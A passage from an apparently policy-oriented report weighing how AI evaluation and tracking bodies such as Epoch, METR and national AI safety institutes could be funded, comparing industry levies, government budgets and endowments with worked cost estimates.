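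A compulsory levy would prevent companies from withdrawing their funding. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. One of those regulators, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, gets most of its income from fees on the banks it supervises. If AI developers had combined annual revenue of $100 billion, a 0.02% levy would raise $20 million a year. But a legislature would have to pass the levy and could later spend the money on something else. The levy would also raise less when the industry's revenue fell.

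Government budgets can spread the cost more widely. The staffing that Pour Demain recommends for the AI Office would need public money until at least 2030. Britain has a spending plan for UK AISI over the same period, and a bill in Congress would authorise five or six years of funding for CAISI. However, a later government can change any such plan.

An endowment would protect a tracker from such changes by funding it from investment returns. At a withdrawal rate of 4% a year, Epoch would need $125 million to cover its 2025 spending of $5 million, and more if its costs kept rising. Donors may hesitate to give so much at once, since they could not take it back if the work became poor. Endowing only the upkeep of a series would cost much less. Paying two employees at Epoch's average cost of about $240,000 each would require an endowment of $12 million, roughly half of Coefficient Giving's October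 grant. Those two could keep a database of models current, although METR would need far more money to write harder tasks and time people on them.
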